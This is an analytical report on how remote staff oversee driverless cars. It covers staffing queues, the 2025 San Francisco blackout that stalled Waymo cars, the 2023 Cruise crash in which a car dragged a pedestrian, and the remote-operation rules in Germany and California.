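How many cars one person can oversee depends partly on how often the cars need help and how long each request takes to handle. When N overseers share one queue of requests, the Erlang C formula gives the probability that a car must wait for help as P = W ÷ (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)! + W), where W = (Aᴺ/N!) × N/(N − A). Here A is the average number of requests per minute from the whole fleet multiplied by the average number of minutes needed to handle one, and it must be less than N. The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a constant average rate, that handling times follow an exponential distribution, and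 that each overseer handles one request at a time.

Waymo's figures can serve as an example, with two assumptions added.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants on duty | 70 | Waymo's letter |
| Cars | 3,000 | Waymo's letter, assuming all are in service |
| Time per request | 20 seconds | Assumption |
| Share of time assistants are busy | 70% | Assumption, leaving time for pauses and busy periods |

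An assistant who worked without stopping could answer 180 requests an hour. At 70% of that rate, 70 assistants could answer 70 × 180 × 0.7 = 8,820 requests an hour. That is about three per car, or one every 20 minutes, as in the fan-out example. Waymo's ratio of 43 cars per assistant is 70% of the upper limit of 61.

In this example, A is 49. According to the formula, only about three requests in 1,000 would wait for a free assistant. If Waymo instead assigned each assistant a fixed group of 43 cars, 70% of requests would wait, and the average wait across all requests would be about 47 seconds. The assistants would be just as busy, but a car would sometimes wait for its own assistant while other assistants sat idle. This is a strong argument for Waymo's shared pool. Waymo loses some of the benefit because it certifies each assistant for particular tasks, so a free assistant can't always answer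 a waiting request.

The result depends heavily on how long each request takes. The beginners in the Karlsruhe experiment took 28 seconds to classify an obstacle. At that speed, Waymo's staff could answer 6,300 requests an hour, or about two per car. Goodall assumes five minutes per request, which would reduce the total to 588 an hour, or one per car every five hours.

At any time, some of the 3,000 cars are parked or charging, so those on the road could request help more often than these figures suggest. But the 70 assistants include members of the team that handles crashes, who may not be free to answer routine requests. The calculation shows how many requests the staff could answer, and Waymo's cars may send far fewer.

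### When many cars ask at once

A large pool copes well with ordinary variation. If the assistants in the example were busy 90% of the time, about 29% of requests would wait, but usually for only about three seconds. But once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them, the backlog grows until demand falls or more people start work.

The formula also assumes that cars request help independently, for example when one meets a fallen branch and another a badly parked van. But a flood or a power cut affects hundreds of cars at once. Suppose 800 cars in one city request help in the same minute, while other cities keep 49 of the 70 assistants busy. The 21 free assistants would need nearly 13 minutes to answer every request. Even if all 70 ignored the other cities, they would need almost four minutes.

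In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) developed a method for staffing a remote center when requests arrive in large batches. They focused mainly on a system in which a car that expects trouble sends simulations of what might happen next to several people, who answer each one before the car gets there, so a single car could occupy many people at once. They concluded that staffing remote centers would still take far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car. They also noted that disasters are another source of large batches of work.

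Goodall estimates that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States if every vehicle were automated. About 12 million vehicles are on the road at any moment, so each operator would cover more than 600. But if an emergency stopped every car in Boston, 147,000 cars would need help at once, nearly eight times the number of operators nationwide.

Goodall's estimate for normal days is probably too low. Goodall assumed one help request per 397 hours of driving, based on how often Waymo's test cars disengaged in California in 2018. A car can send many requests without disengaging, as Cruise's figures suggest.

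### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car would sometimes send a request for a human assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo (2026) described the events in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services.

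| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | Some signals are out, but Waymo's cars have no notable trouble |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests rise well above normal, and answers take longer |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up efforts to park or recall its cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

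Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition, which covers cars that cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo says the total also includes stops caused by ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of the stops, the car ended up driving on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car.

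Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one at the substation, according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The agency also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this figure seems to count stops, not cars.

City dispatchers, who were best placed to tell Waymo which cars to move first, had trouble reaching the company. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited 53 minutes for an answer, KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports. Waymo blamed the surge in requests for these delays too.

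Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If every crossing had required a 20-second answer, the work would have taken 39 hours in total. Fewer than four assistants could have handled it if the requests had been spread evenly from noon to 11 p.m. If the requests had all arrived in a single hour, Waymo would have needed 39 assistants, and only 21 were free in the example above.

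The timing of the requests probably mattered more than their total number. Each request may also have taken longer than usual, since an assistant had to judge a dark intersection full of confused drivers. Waymo has not said how many requests it received, how many assistants were working, or why the surge came about five hours after the first signals failed. The sun set around 5 p.m., which may have made unlit signals harder to recognize.

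The way the cars request help made the backlog worse. Waymo's cars usually resolve a problem themselves before an assistant answers, but according to the filing, cars uncertain about a dark signal wait until an assistant handles the request. Waiting is a sensible precaution for one car, but hundreds of cars waiting at once can block a city. Stanford CIS similarly criticizes treating each car as independent instead of as part of a larger system.

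Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The timeline partly supports this view, since nearly an hour passed between the surge and the suspension of rides. But the software also contributed to the problem because it made cars wait for an answer.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so cars there need less confirmation. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, said that in a regionwide outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

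This change should shorten the queue much more than hiring a few more assistants would, but it also removes a human check at intersections where other drivers may behave unpredictably. It is worthwhile if the cars handle dark signals as well as Waymo says. It would not help in an emergency that Waymo has not anticipated. After an earthquake, for example, cars might request help with rubble, broken roads and people walking in the street, possibly over a damaged phone network.

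Tesla used the blackout to promote its own service. Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* that the company told the commission its American staff are more reliable and know local road rules better. Local knowledge might speed up some answers, but 70 assistants in Texas would also have faced a backlog if too many cars had requested help at once.

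### Cruise's figures from 2023

Cruise disclosed more about its remote assistance than the companies operating in 2026 have. After a New York Times report in November 2023, its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that remote staff were assisting Cruise's cars 2–4% of the time. A spokesperson added that a car typically started a remote assistance session every four to five miles, and that Cruise had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* reports these figures.

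These figures are reasonably consistent. One assistant would be busy 80% of the time with 20 cars that each need help 4% of the time, and 30% of the time with 15 cars that each need help 2% of the time. Assuming the cars averaged 10 mph, each car started a session about every 27 minutes, and each session lasted between roughly half a minute and a minute, longer than the 20 seconds assumed for Waymo.

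Cruise's cars often started a session before they were certain they needed help, for example when something blocked the path ahead, so some sessions may have ended without the assistant doing anything. Vogt saw little financial benefit in reducing the 2–4% much further and thought it was useful to have people review some situations.

At Cruise's rate, 3,000 cars on the road would keep 60 to 120 assistants busy. Waymo's 70 assistants would struggle with that workload, so its cars probably need less of their assistants' time than Cruise's did, although parked cars explain part of the difference.

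Waymo's cars don't necessarily request help less often than Cruise's. Waymo says its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, an average of nearly 24,000 miles an hour. At that rate, the staff in the earlier example could answer one request every 2.7 miles, which is more often than Cruise's cars started a session. The number of staff therefore doesn't show whether Waymo's cars make a request every few miles or every few hundred.

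### The dispute over publishing request rates

When Markey asked for this information in 2026, the companies gave reasons for withholding it. Waymo wrote that its request rate would show competitors how fast its engineering was improving and how it planned to expand. It also argued that the raw number is a poor measure of how well the ADS performs, and that requests per mile have fallen. May Mobility wrote that its rate changes constantly and that companies have no standard way of counting requests, so the figures could mislead people.

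Waymo also treats its ratio of assistants to cars as a trade secret, although its letter gives the number of assistants and the size of the fleet. Two weeks after the letter, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio at a hearing in San Francisco, according to the SFCTA.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that the public needs the rates to judge how autonomous the cars are. It especially criticizes Tesla for withholding them, because Tesla's staff can also drive the cars remotely.

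The companies are right that the raw rate of requests is a poor measure of autonomy. A cautious car may ask for confirmation when it could have managed alone, and a company can reduce requests by improving its software or by requiring fewer checks. But May Mobility's complaint about counting is a better argument for a common definition than for secrecy. The companies could separately report requests, answers a person gave, and answers that changed what the car did.

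Waymo has shown that it can publish a number and explain the number's limits. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a January 9, 2026 conference with the California commission, Waymo would not say how many cars had stalled in the blackout. Three weeks later, Waymo voluntarily disclosed the 1,593 stops and noted that not all of them involved dark traffic signals.

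Missy Cummings directs a robotics center at George Mason University and used to advise NHTSA. According to Carrier Management, she wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and make sure companies have backup staff for a catastrophic failure. She and Koopman also think companies should need additional permits once their fleets exceed a certain size.

A company could have enough staff for an ordinary day but too few for a blackout, so average request rates would not answer this criticism. A regulator would learn more from the longest waits in the busiest hours, and from a drill in which several hundred cars send help requests at once. These results would also reveal less about a company's engineering than its request rate does, so companies would have a weaker case for keeping them secret.

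## What Cruise's remote staff saw in the crash of October 2, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Staff in Arizona had a live connection to the car within about five seconds, while it was still moving, so a shortage of remote staff was not the problem. But the car had set off again without waiting for them, and Cruise's managers didn't receive a clear report of the dragging until more than six hours later.

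Most of what outsiders know comes from two investigations that Cruise paid for. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company's staff knew and what they told regulators, while Exponent, an engineering consultancy, looked for the technical cause. Cruise published both reports in January 2024, with much of Exponent's blacked out (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports' timelines and criticizes the car's design more sharply than either report.

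### The crash from three places

At about 9:29 p.m., the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light at Market Street. On the far side of the intersection, a woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. She tumbled over its hood and roof and landed face down in front of the Cruise car, which hit her 0.78 seconds later. The Nissan's driver fled the scene.

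The table counts from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | The car | Remote staff in Arizona | Managers in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Hits the woman at 18.6 mph | Not watching | Unaware |
| 1.78 s | Stops | – | – |
| 1.83 s | Starts moving again | – | – |
| Within seconds | Sends a three-second clip | Can see the collision | – |
| Within about 5 s | Still dragging her | Have live video and sound | – |
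| 5.8 s | Registers a fault and begins to stop | Connected | – |
| 8.8 s | Comes to rest | Connected | – |
| 3 min | Sends a 14-second clip without the dragging | Receive the clip | – |
| 8 min | Stationary | Emergency responders ask them to keep the car still | – |
| 20 min | Stationary | – | Label the crash a minor collision |
| 2 hours | – | – | Raise it to the most serious category |
| 6 hours 16 min | – | – | An engineer reports that the car moved with the woman underneath |
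| 9 hours | – | – | The full video reaches the main discussion channel |

The times for the car are precise because its computers recorded them. The times for the first clip and the live connection are only approximate, and Koopman thinks the live picture was slightly delayed.

The car stood still for only a twentieth of a second. Remote staff in Arizona could not have looked at a picture and answered a question in that time, even over a perfect connection.

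### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated how serious it was and chose a response, based partly on what the car had hit and whether the impact was at the front, rear or side. In this crash, the software wrongly identified a side impact, so it chose to pull over in the outermost lane when it should have made an emergency stop.

Exponent traces the mistake to the instant before the impact. The software located collisions using its latest tracking data on nearby objects, which depended on lidar. The woman was lying where the lidar sensors picked up only a raised leg, bent out toward the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car.

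A second error was in the car's map, which had the wrong label for the edge of the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, and the pullover response would normally have let it stay there, but the wrong label caused the ADS to search for another place to stop.

The software had also been losing track of the woman since the Nissan hit her, and it last classified her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her too. According to Exponent, this did not affect what the car did afterward, including moving off by itself, because the software treated anything other than a vehicle as a possible person when choosing its response.

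Several pieces of evidence contradicted a simple side impact:

- The ADS had started to brake and steer a quarter of a second before the impact because it detected something in the space ahead.
- At 0.23 seconds, the left front wheel ran over the woman and set off the anti-lock brakes.
- The wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the car came to rest. The ADS briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.
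- At 3.8 seconds, the traction control system reacted because her body was resisting the car's movement.
- By 5.8 seconds, the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the other wheels.

A pothole or a slippery road could also set off the anti-lock brakes or traction control. But because a pedestrian had just disappeared from the world model, these signals should have made the car stay where it was.

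The car eventually stopped because the ADS mistook the mismatch in the wheel data for a malfunction and entered a fault state, much like those in General Motors' 2018 petition. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, reportedly told colleagues the next day that it was good the car had stopped after 20 feet, since the software could have kept it moving for up to 100 feet or a full block to find a place to pull over.

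### What the remote staff reported

The only record of the remote staff's account is the notes a Cruise employee took while interviewing them on October 10 and 12. One operator saw the "ped flung onto hood of AV" and said, "You could see and hear the bumps." Another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side."

Quinn Emanuel did not learn of these two operators until after Cruise's layoffs on December 14. One then declined an interview and the other did not respond, so the investigators could not check the notes.

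Koopman concludes that the remote team seemed to know of the dragging almost immediately. That goes further than the notes, because neither quotation mentions a person under a moving car. The first operator may have heard the wheel go over the woman, and the second may have seen the car pull over without knowing where she was. In terms of situation awareness, the notes are good evidence that the operators perceived events, but not that they comprehended them.

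The remark about the hood is also hard to interpret. According to Exponent, the woman was on the Nissan's hood and then on the road before the Cruise car reached her. Koopman, relying on the operator's account, thinks she was at least partly on the Cruise car's hood before it ran her over. The operator connected several seconds after the impact and could not have watched it live, so the remark was probably based on a recording. The operator may have confused the two cars in a short clip.

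The investigators did not establish whether either operator understood that the car was dragging the pedestrian, or whether either told anyone about it that night. Two other people remembered discussion of the car's second movement that evening or early the next morning, but Quinn Emanuel could not verify this and thought most of the evidence contradicted it.

On October 3, an NHTSA official asked Cruise whether its remote staff could detect that the pedestrian was trapped. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, answered "Yes", and gave the same answer about the car's sensors. Wood overstated what the car could detect. A camera recorded the woman's legs, but the software that decided whether to move did not track them. His answer about the staff could be true of the minutes after the car stopped, when they were talking to emergency responders, even if it was not true of the critical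 seconds before.

Koopman also found no sign that anyone at Cruise or its contractors had called the emergency services. A bystander's call reached 911 two minutes after the crash. Koopman recommends that remote staff call whenever they suspect an injury, as Waymo's assistant did after the Santa Monica crash in 2026.

### Would a better screen have helped?

A better screen could have helped very little during these nine seconds. If the connection opened at five seconds, an operator had 0.8 seconds to recognize the danger and stop the car before it began stopping by itself. According to Exponent, attentive drivers take an average of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond to a hazard they expect, and 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected one at night. The operator would also have been looking at an unfamiliar street, and the command would have needed time to reach the car.

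The type of display would still have made some difference. A drawing based on the world model would probably have left the woman out, since the ADS was not tracking her. The left camera could have shown her legs, if the operator had that view and looked at it. The sound of the bumps may have been the quickest clue, because an operator can hear it without knowing which camera to check.

The operator would have had more time if the car had not stopped in response to its wheel data and had continued for the full 100 feet. At the car's top speed of 7.7 mph, the remaining 80 feet would have taken about seven seconds. An alert operator with a clear view and a stop button might then have prevented most of that dragging, but the car would still have dragged the woman some distance before anyone could react.

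If the car had waited for a human before moving again, the operator could have watched the clip, checked the side cameras and listened to people in the street. Emergency responders reached the car within about eight minutes and asked the remote staff to keep it in place. If the car had still been waiting when they arrived, it would not have dragged the pedestrian.

Even if the car had waited for permission to pull over, an operator who could see only the road ahead might have approved. The assistant in Austin answered a specific question wrongly even though the car was stationary. After a collision, the display would therefore need to show the areas beside and under the car, and the operator should have to account for everyone who had been nearby before giving permission.

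Another possible remedy was to improve the software, since the car would have made an emergency stop without help if it had correctly identified a frontal impact. Cruise chose this kind of solution, and wrote in its recall report that the updated software would have kept the car stationary. The update should help in similar crashes, but it still depends on the car correctly identifying what it has hit. A rule that the car must wait for a human after any possible collision with a person would also cover mistakes that Cruise had not anticipated.

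Koopman recommends that a car wait at least briefly for remote assistance after a collision, even if it blocks traffic. He suspects that criticism of stranded robotaxis had encouraged Cruise to get its cars out of the way quickly. That criticism was reasonable, but waiting after a collision would cause far less disruption than waiting at every dark traffic light, because collisions are much rarer. Cruise's software already distinguished vehicles from other objects, so it could have let the car pull over after a bump with another car and made it wait for remote assistance after hitting anything else.

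### How the news reached managers

Cruise's incident team opened an online "war room" on the night of the crash, and more than 200 employees came and went over the next day. Many worked from other parts of the country. The group was supposed to find out what had happened and decide what to do, but soon concentrated on correcting news reports that blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan.

The 14-second clip clearly showed the Nissan hitting the woman but ended before the Cruise car dragged her. Managers could therefore easily mistake reliable evidence about the first collision for evidence about the whole event. Before 1 a.m. the communications team had drafted a statement for reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after the impact.

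Better information was already available from a contractor at the scene, who had seen blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car finally stopped and had photographed the trail. Cruise told the contractor to bring in the phone instead of posting the pictures in the usual channel. The contractor thought this was to protect the woman's privacy. The pictures reached a company database at 2:23 a.m. More than 100 employees opened the database from 5:11 a.m. onward, but Cruise's records do not show who looked at the pictures.

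The car's full 45-second video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system didn't notify anyone until it had processed all the car's other data. A link appeared in the war room at 6:28 a.m. A separate notification for the crash video could have alerted staff more than four hours earlier.

At 3:45 a.m. Wood told the war room that the car had driven forward after its first stop. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car while it moved, and Wood replied "I believe so". Wood had worked out what happened from data the car had sent to the remote assistance center, and anyone at Cruise with access to the center's records could apparently have done the same hours earlier.

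Quinn Emanuel found no indication that Cruise had spoken to the operators who dealt with the car before its internal review more than a week later. The company also had not fully followed its own plan for serious incidents, which one interviewee said staff had abandoned as "too manually intensive". A short call from the war room to Arizona might have provided the missing information, as might a simple post-collision form asking operators whether the car had moved after the impact and where any injured person was.

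After Wood's message, senior leaders discussed the dragging in meetings at 6:00 and 6:45 a.m., but some of the people who briefed officials later that day said they had not heard about it.

### What regulators and reporters saw

Cruise planned to play the full video at the October 3 briefings and wait for questions. Its staff did not intend to point out the dragging and said they expected officials to notice it. Wood played the video from a home computer with a poor internet connection.

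| Audience | What they saw on October 3 | What they learned about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Full video, with connection problems | Its adviser noticed the car move again but did not ask about dragging, according to Cruise |
| NHTSA | Video that froze or went blank, and that Wood once paused at the impact and did not restart | Not told in the meeting; received the full video that afternoon |
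| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed | Not told; received the full video on October 13 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | No video; Cruise says it offered one, which the commission's analyst denies | Not told; received the full video on October 19 |
| City transport, police and fire officials | Full video, played repeatedly without problems | Saw the car move with the woman underneath and asked about it |
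| Reporters | A slowed-down clip that ended around the impact | Cruise told some of them that the car had stopped immediately |

The DMV, which issues permits for driverless cars in California, maintained that the video it saw ended at the car's first stop. Most of the Cruise employees at that meeting remembered playing the full video, but one agreed with the DMV. A check of Wood's computer did not show who was right. Quinn Emanuel thinks that Cruise probably played or tried to play the full video, and that connection problems may have kept the DMV from seeing the end.

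The meeting with city officials shows how much a clear picture can help. Two of the four Cruise employees there had never seen the full video, and both immediately noticed the car moving again. One compared the movement to a "jolt of lightning". The other noticed the movement but not the dragging, so viewers can miss part of what happened even when the picture is clear. The officials then watched the video as many as six times, which a remote assistant deciding whether a car should move cannot do.

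Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the second movement, although the agency requires companies to describe what happens before, during and after a crash. A paralegal prepared both reports. Two senior employees approved the first, and nobody else reviewed the second. Cruise added the movement in early November, after General Motors urged Cruise to be more complete.

### Conclusions, criticism and consequences

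Quinn Emanuel blames poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but it found no proof that employees had set out to mislead them. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon, which makes a plan to hide the dragging from regulators unlikely. Yet employees recalled colleagues saying after the DMV meeting that Cruise was lucky the agency had not noticed the dragging. Some staff knew that an important regulator might have missed it and did not correct the mistake.

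The evidence on what Cruise told reporters is less favorable to the company. Senior leaders learned of the dragging on the morning of October 3 and chose not to change the company's public account. Staff continued to tell reporters that the car had stopped immediately and to show them the shortened clip. Smith argues in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Cruise misled the public and at some point began doing so intentionally. The internal messages support that view better than they support Quinn Emanuel's milder conclusion.

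Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but did not interview the regulators. Smith notes that the firm's report reveals almost nothing about discussions inside General Motors, which was also a client of the firm. Smith also criticizes the heavy redactions in Exponent's report, which limit what outsiders can learn about how the collision software worked. Smith is uneasy about reducing the case to a driverless car dragging a pedestrian, because that leaves out the driver who hit her first and fled.

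According to Koopman, the Cruise car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman considers this inconsistent with a California law that requires drivers to slow down or take other care for people in a crosswalk. The car also failed to treat the Nissan hitting her in the next lane as a warning.

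Exponent thinks a human driver probably could not have avoided the second collision. But it calculated that the car could have avoided touching the pedestrian by braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. The car sent its braking command about half a second after she landed. Koopman objects that Exponent sometimes judges the car as a very capable machine and sometimes as an ordinary human driver. The objection is fair, since companies promote fast reactions as an advantage of these cars. Exponent and Koopman agree about the dragging, as Exponent writes that an attentive human would not have driven on without investigating.

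NHTSA opened an investigation on October 16 into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the safety of the cars and the company's failure to disclose the second movement. The DMV said it had learned of the movement from another government agency. Cruise soon paused driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 driving systems. In December the Public Utilities Commission ordered the company to explain why it should not face penalties for giving incomplete and misleading information, and Cruise offered $75,000 to settle.

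On October 3, Vogt and the chief operating officer had rejected a suggestion to ground the fleet until engineers found a fix. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event. By January 2024, 11 employees connected with the briefings had left, and Cruise had cut its workforce by 24%. Its new leadership wrote to regulators that "we deeply regret our failures" and promised to work more openly with them, but General Motors ended the robotaxi business before the end of 2024.

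### Waymo's cars after a collision

Waymo's cars may also move after a collision before a person has assessed the scene, because Waymo designed them to pull over "with or without" an operator's confirmation. According to the company's February 2026 letter to Markey, the operator confirms only that a collision has occurred, so the operator may not have checked whether the car can move safely.

In the Cruise crash, an alert that took 100 milliseconds, Waymo's target, would have arrived about 1.7 seconds before the car moved again. By Exponent's figures, that is too little time for a person to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, even without counting the time a command takes to reach the car. A faster alert therefore does not prevent this kind of mistake unless the car waits for an answer.

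Waymo's cars would not necessarily repeat the Cruise crash. They may be better at recognizing a person close to or under the car, and the letter does not describe the checks they make before pulling over. The car in Santa Monica stayed in its lane until a remote assistant directed it to the curb. This was safer, but the letter does not describe it as a general rule for collisions with people.

Pulling over automatically makes sense in other situations, because a car that stops on a fast road after a minor bump with another vehicle could cause a second, worse crash. Waymo could keep automatic pullovers for those cases and require its cars to wait whenever they may have hit a person. Regulators could ask for evidence from tests in which a dummy ends up partly under the car, out of the lidar's view.

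## What laws and standards require

After the Cruise crash, regulators had to rely on the company for the video and for an account of what its staff knew. Rules can reduce that dependence by specifying in advance what information must reach the overseer, how quickly someone must respond, what qualifications the overseer needs, and what the company must record. Germany and California have gone furthest in setting such rules.

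| Question | Germany's Technical Supervisor | California's remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What information must arrive? | Proposed maneuvers, data for judging them, and the state of the car's systems | The car's location and status |
| How quickly must someone respond? | No fixed number of seconds | Within 30 seconds to emergency officials; no fixed time for the car's own requests |
| What qualifications does the person need? | A technical qualification and training | A driver's license and training |
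| What must the company record? | Data on each intervention, including latency | Sensor data from the 30 seconds before a crash |

### Germany's Technical Supervisor

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires a Technical Supervisor for driverless cars. This person can deactivate the car during a trip and approve maneuvers remotely. The car must be able to drive without the supervisor watching it constantly, so the job is mostly remote assistance.

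If the car can get past the fallen branch in the earlier example only by breaking a traffic rule, such as crossing a solid line, it must first put itself in a minimal risk condition. It then proposes maneuvers and sends the supervisor data for judging them. The supervisor may approve a maneuver only if the data are good enough to assess the situation and the maneuver would not endanger anyone. If the supervisor specifies a maneuver that would put people at risk, the car must refuse it.

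The supervisor therefore approves an action instead of answering a question of fact. Under this procedure, the assistant in Austin would probably have had to decide whether the car should drive past the bus, which makes the consequences clearer than a question about the bus's signals. But the procedure starts only when the car detects that a traffic rule prevents it from continuing, so it would not start if the car wrongly classified the signals as off.

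The Act also requires the car to signal to the supervisor, by light, sound or some other perceptible means, when it needs an approval or should be deactivated. The car must show the state of its own systems. The Act does not specify how sharp or recent the supervisor's picture must be.

The car's owner must store data whenever the supervisor intervenes and after crashes, near misses and disruptions. The data include the commands sent to the car, the latency and the available bandwidth. Investigators could use these records to check whether a slow connection contributed to a wrong answer, as Markey's office suggested might have happened in Austin. They would still need a recording of the screen to know what the supervisor saw.

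A 2022 ordinance set the supervisor's qualifications, which include a degree or technician's certificate in a field such as mechanical or electrical engineering. This training would help a supervisor understand a faulty sensor but is less obviously useful for deciding whether a pedestrian is about to cross. The control center staff who tried the German Aerospace Center's first workstation had years of experience in public transport, but some might not have qualified.

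Germany regulates remote driving under a separate ordinance, which took effect on December 1, 2025, for a five-year trial. The ordinance treats the person at the remote controls as the vehicle's driver. Germany thus distinguishes approving a maneuver from carrying it out, much as SAE International does.

### California's rules of April 2026

On April 28, 2026, California adopted the biggest change to its driverless car rules since 2018, according to the California State Assembly (2026). The California DMV's testing rules set separate requirements for remote assistants and remote drivers, and the DMV's *Order to Adopt* applies the same requirements to commercial services.

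| Requirement | Remote assistant | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| DMV permit | No | Yes |
| Driver's license | Valid now | Valid for the past three years |
| Driving record | No requirement | At most one violation point, no fault in a crash that hurt or killed someone, and no drunk-driving conviction in ten years |
| Training | Certified for each type of request | Certified for each type of task |
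| Fatigue | No requirement | Company must describe how it assesses and reduces the risk |

An earlier draft of the proposal would have required permits for assistants as well. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the agency revised the proposal twice after the first round of public comments. A marked-up version from January, the DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), appears to remove the permit requirement for assistants. Demanding more of people who steer a car than of people who advise it is reasonable. The difference is harder to justify for fatigue, since a tired assistant can also give a wrong answer and Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts.

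Both kinds of staff must be able to immobilize the car and bring it to a controlled stop in its current path. This is hard to reconcile with British terminology, which does not count an immediate safety-critical intervention as remote assistance. Being able to stop the car also helps in an emergency only if someone is already watching. Cruise's staff got a live picture less than a second before their car began to stop by itself. The requirement is more useful after a crash, when firefighters want to be sure the car won't move.

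The rules require the car to have a communication link that carries its location and status, and the company must monitor both the car and the link continuously over a redundant network. If the car carries passengers, staff must also be able to talk with them. The company decides what appears on the assistant's screen, but it must give the DMV a description and photographs of the screens, speakers and controls that its staff use.

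The time limits protect emergency services. Since July 1, 2026, companies applying for driverless permits for vehicles under 10,001 pounds have had to certify that staff will answer an emergency official's call within 30 seconds. By comparison, city dispatchers once waited 53 minutes for Waymo to answer during the San Francisco blackout. Officials near the car must also be able to reach staff within 30 seconds through a voice link. Emergency officials can order a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

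The person who answers must have "situational awareness" of the car, but the clause does not specify what they must see or know. The requirement could be hard to meet if the DMV takes it seriously, because beginners in the Karlsruhe experiment needed 28 seconds just to classify one obstacle. To be ready within 30 seconds, staff would probably need software that finds the right car from the caller's description and immediately shows why it has stopped.

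The section on remote assistants sets no time limit for answering help requests from the car itself. It requires companies to explain how they assign requests and how they decide how many assistants to have available. That would let the DMV ask about staffing for a blackout before one happens, but the rule does not require companies to have enough assistants to handle one.

Companies must keep at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision and preserve it for three years. That requirement would not have covered much of what mattered in the Cruise crash, because the car dragged the pedestrian after the collision. The DMV may request more in connection with a collision report, including camera footage with the tracked objects marked on it. Such footage would help investigators see which people the software had missed, but it would not necessarily match what an assistant saw.

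Companies testing driverless cars must also file monthly reports on cars that became immobilized. The reports cover how long each car stood still, whether remote assistance tried to move it, how it was finally moved, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. Regulators will therefore learn how often remote help failed to get a car moving, but not how often cars signaled for help.

### The freeway restriction on Waymo

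The new rules let the DMV limit part of a company's operations without suspending its permit. On November 11, 2026, the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways because of two incidents. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, and that another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Kelety's (2026) *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* dates the incidents to November 5 and 6 and reports that the DMV also cited similar ones on May 18.

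Neither the DMV nor Waymo mentioned remote staff in the statements these reports quote. The only sign that remote staff were involved comes from May, when a rider filmed a Waymo car speeding through a freeway work zone. According to SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026), the rider's second video showed that a remote operator had taken over the car beforehand. This is weak evidence because Waymo says it has never used remote drivers, so the video may show only that an assistant had answered a request.

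However, remote assistance was part of Waymo's attempted fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists better recognition of work zones, lower speeds near them, and "more Remote Assistance capability" for cars that enter one. Waymo resumed freeway driving on June 25, less than five months before the ban. On November 19 it filed another recall over closed freeway lanes, and The Straits Times reported the next day that the company was still working on the remedy. A remote assistant can help a car leave a work zone, but workers are already at risk once the car has entered.

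### Britain and the United Nations

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 distinguishes journeys with a "user-in-charge", a person on board who can take over, from journeys without one. When there is no user-in-charge, a licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the trip. This makes a company answerable for oversight even if no single employee is watching the car.

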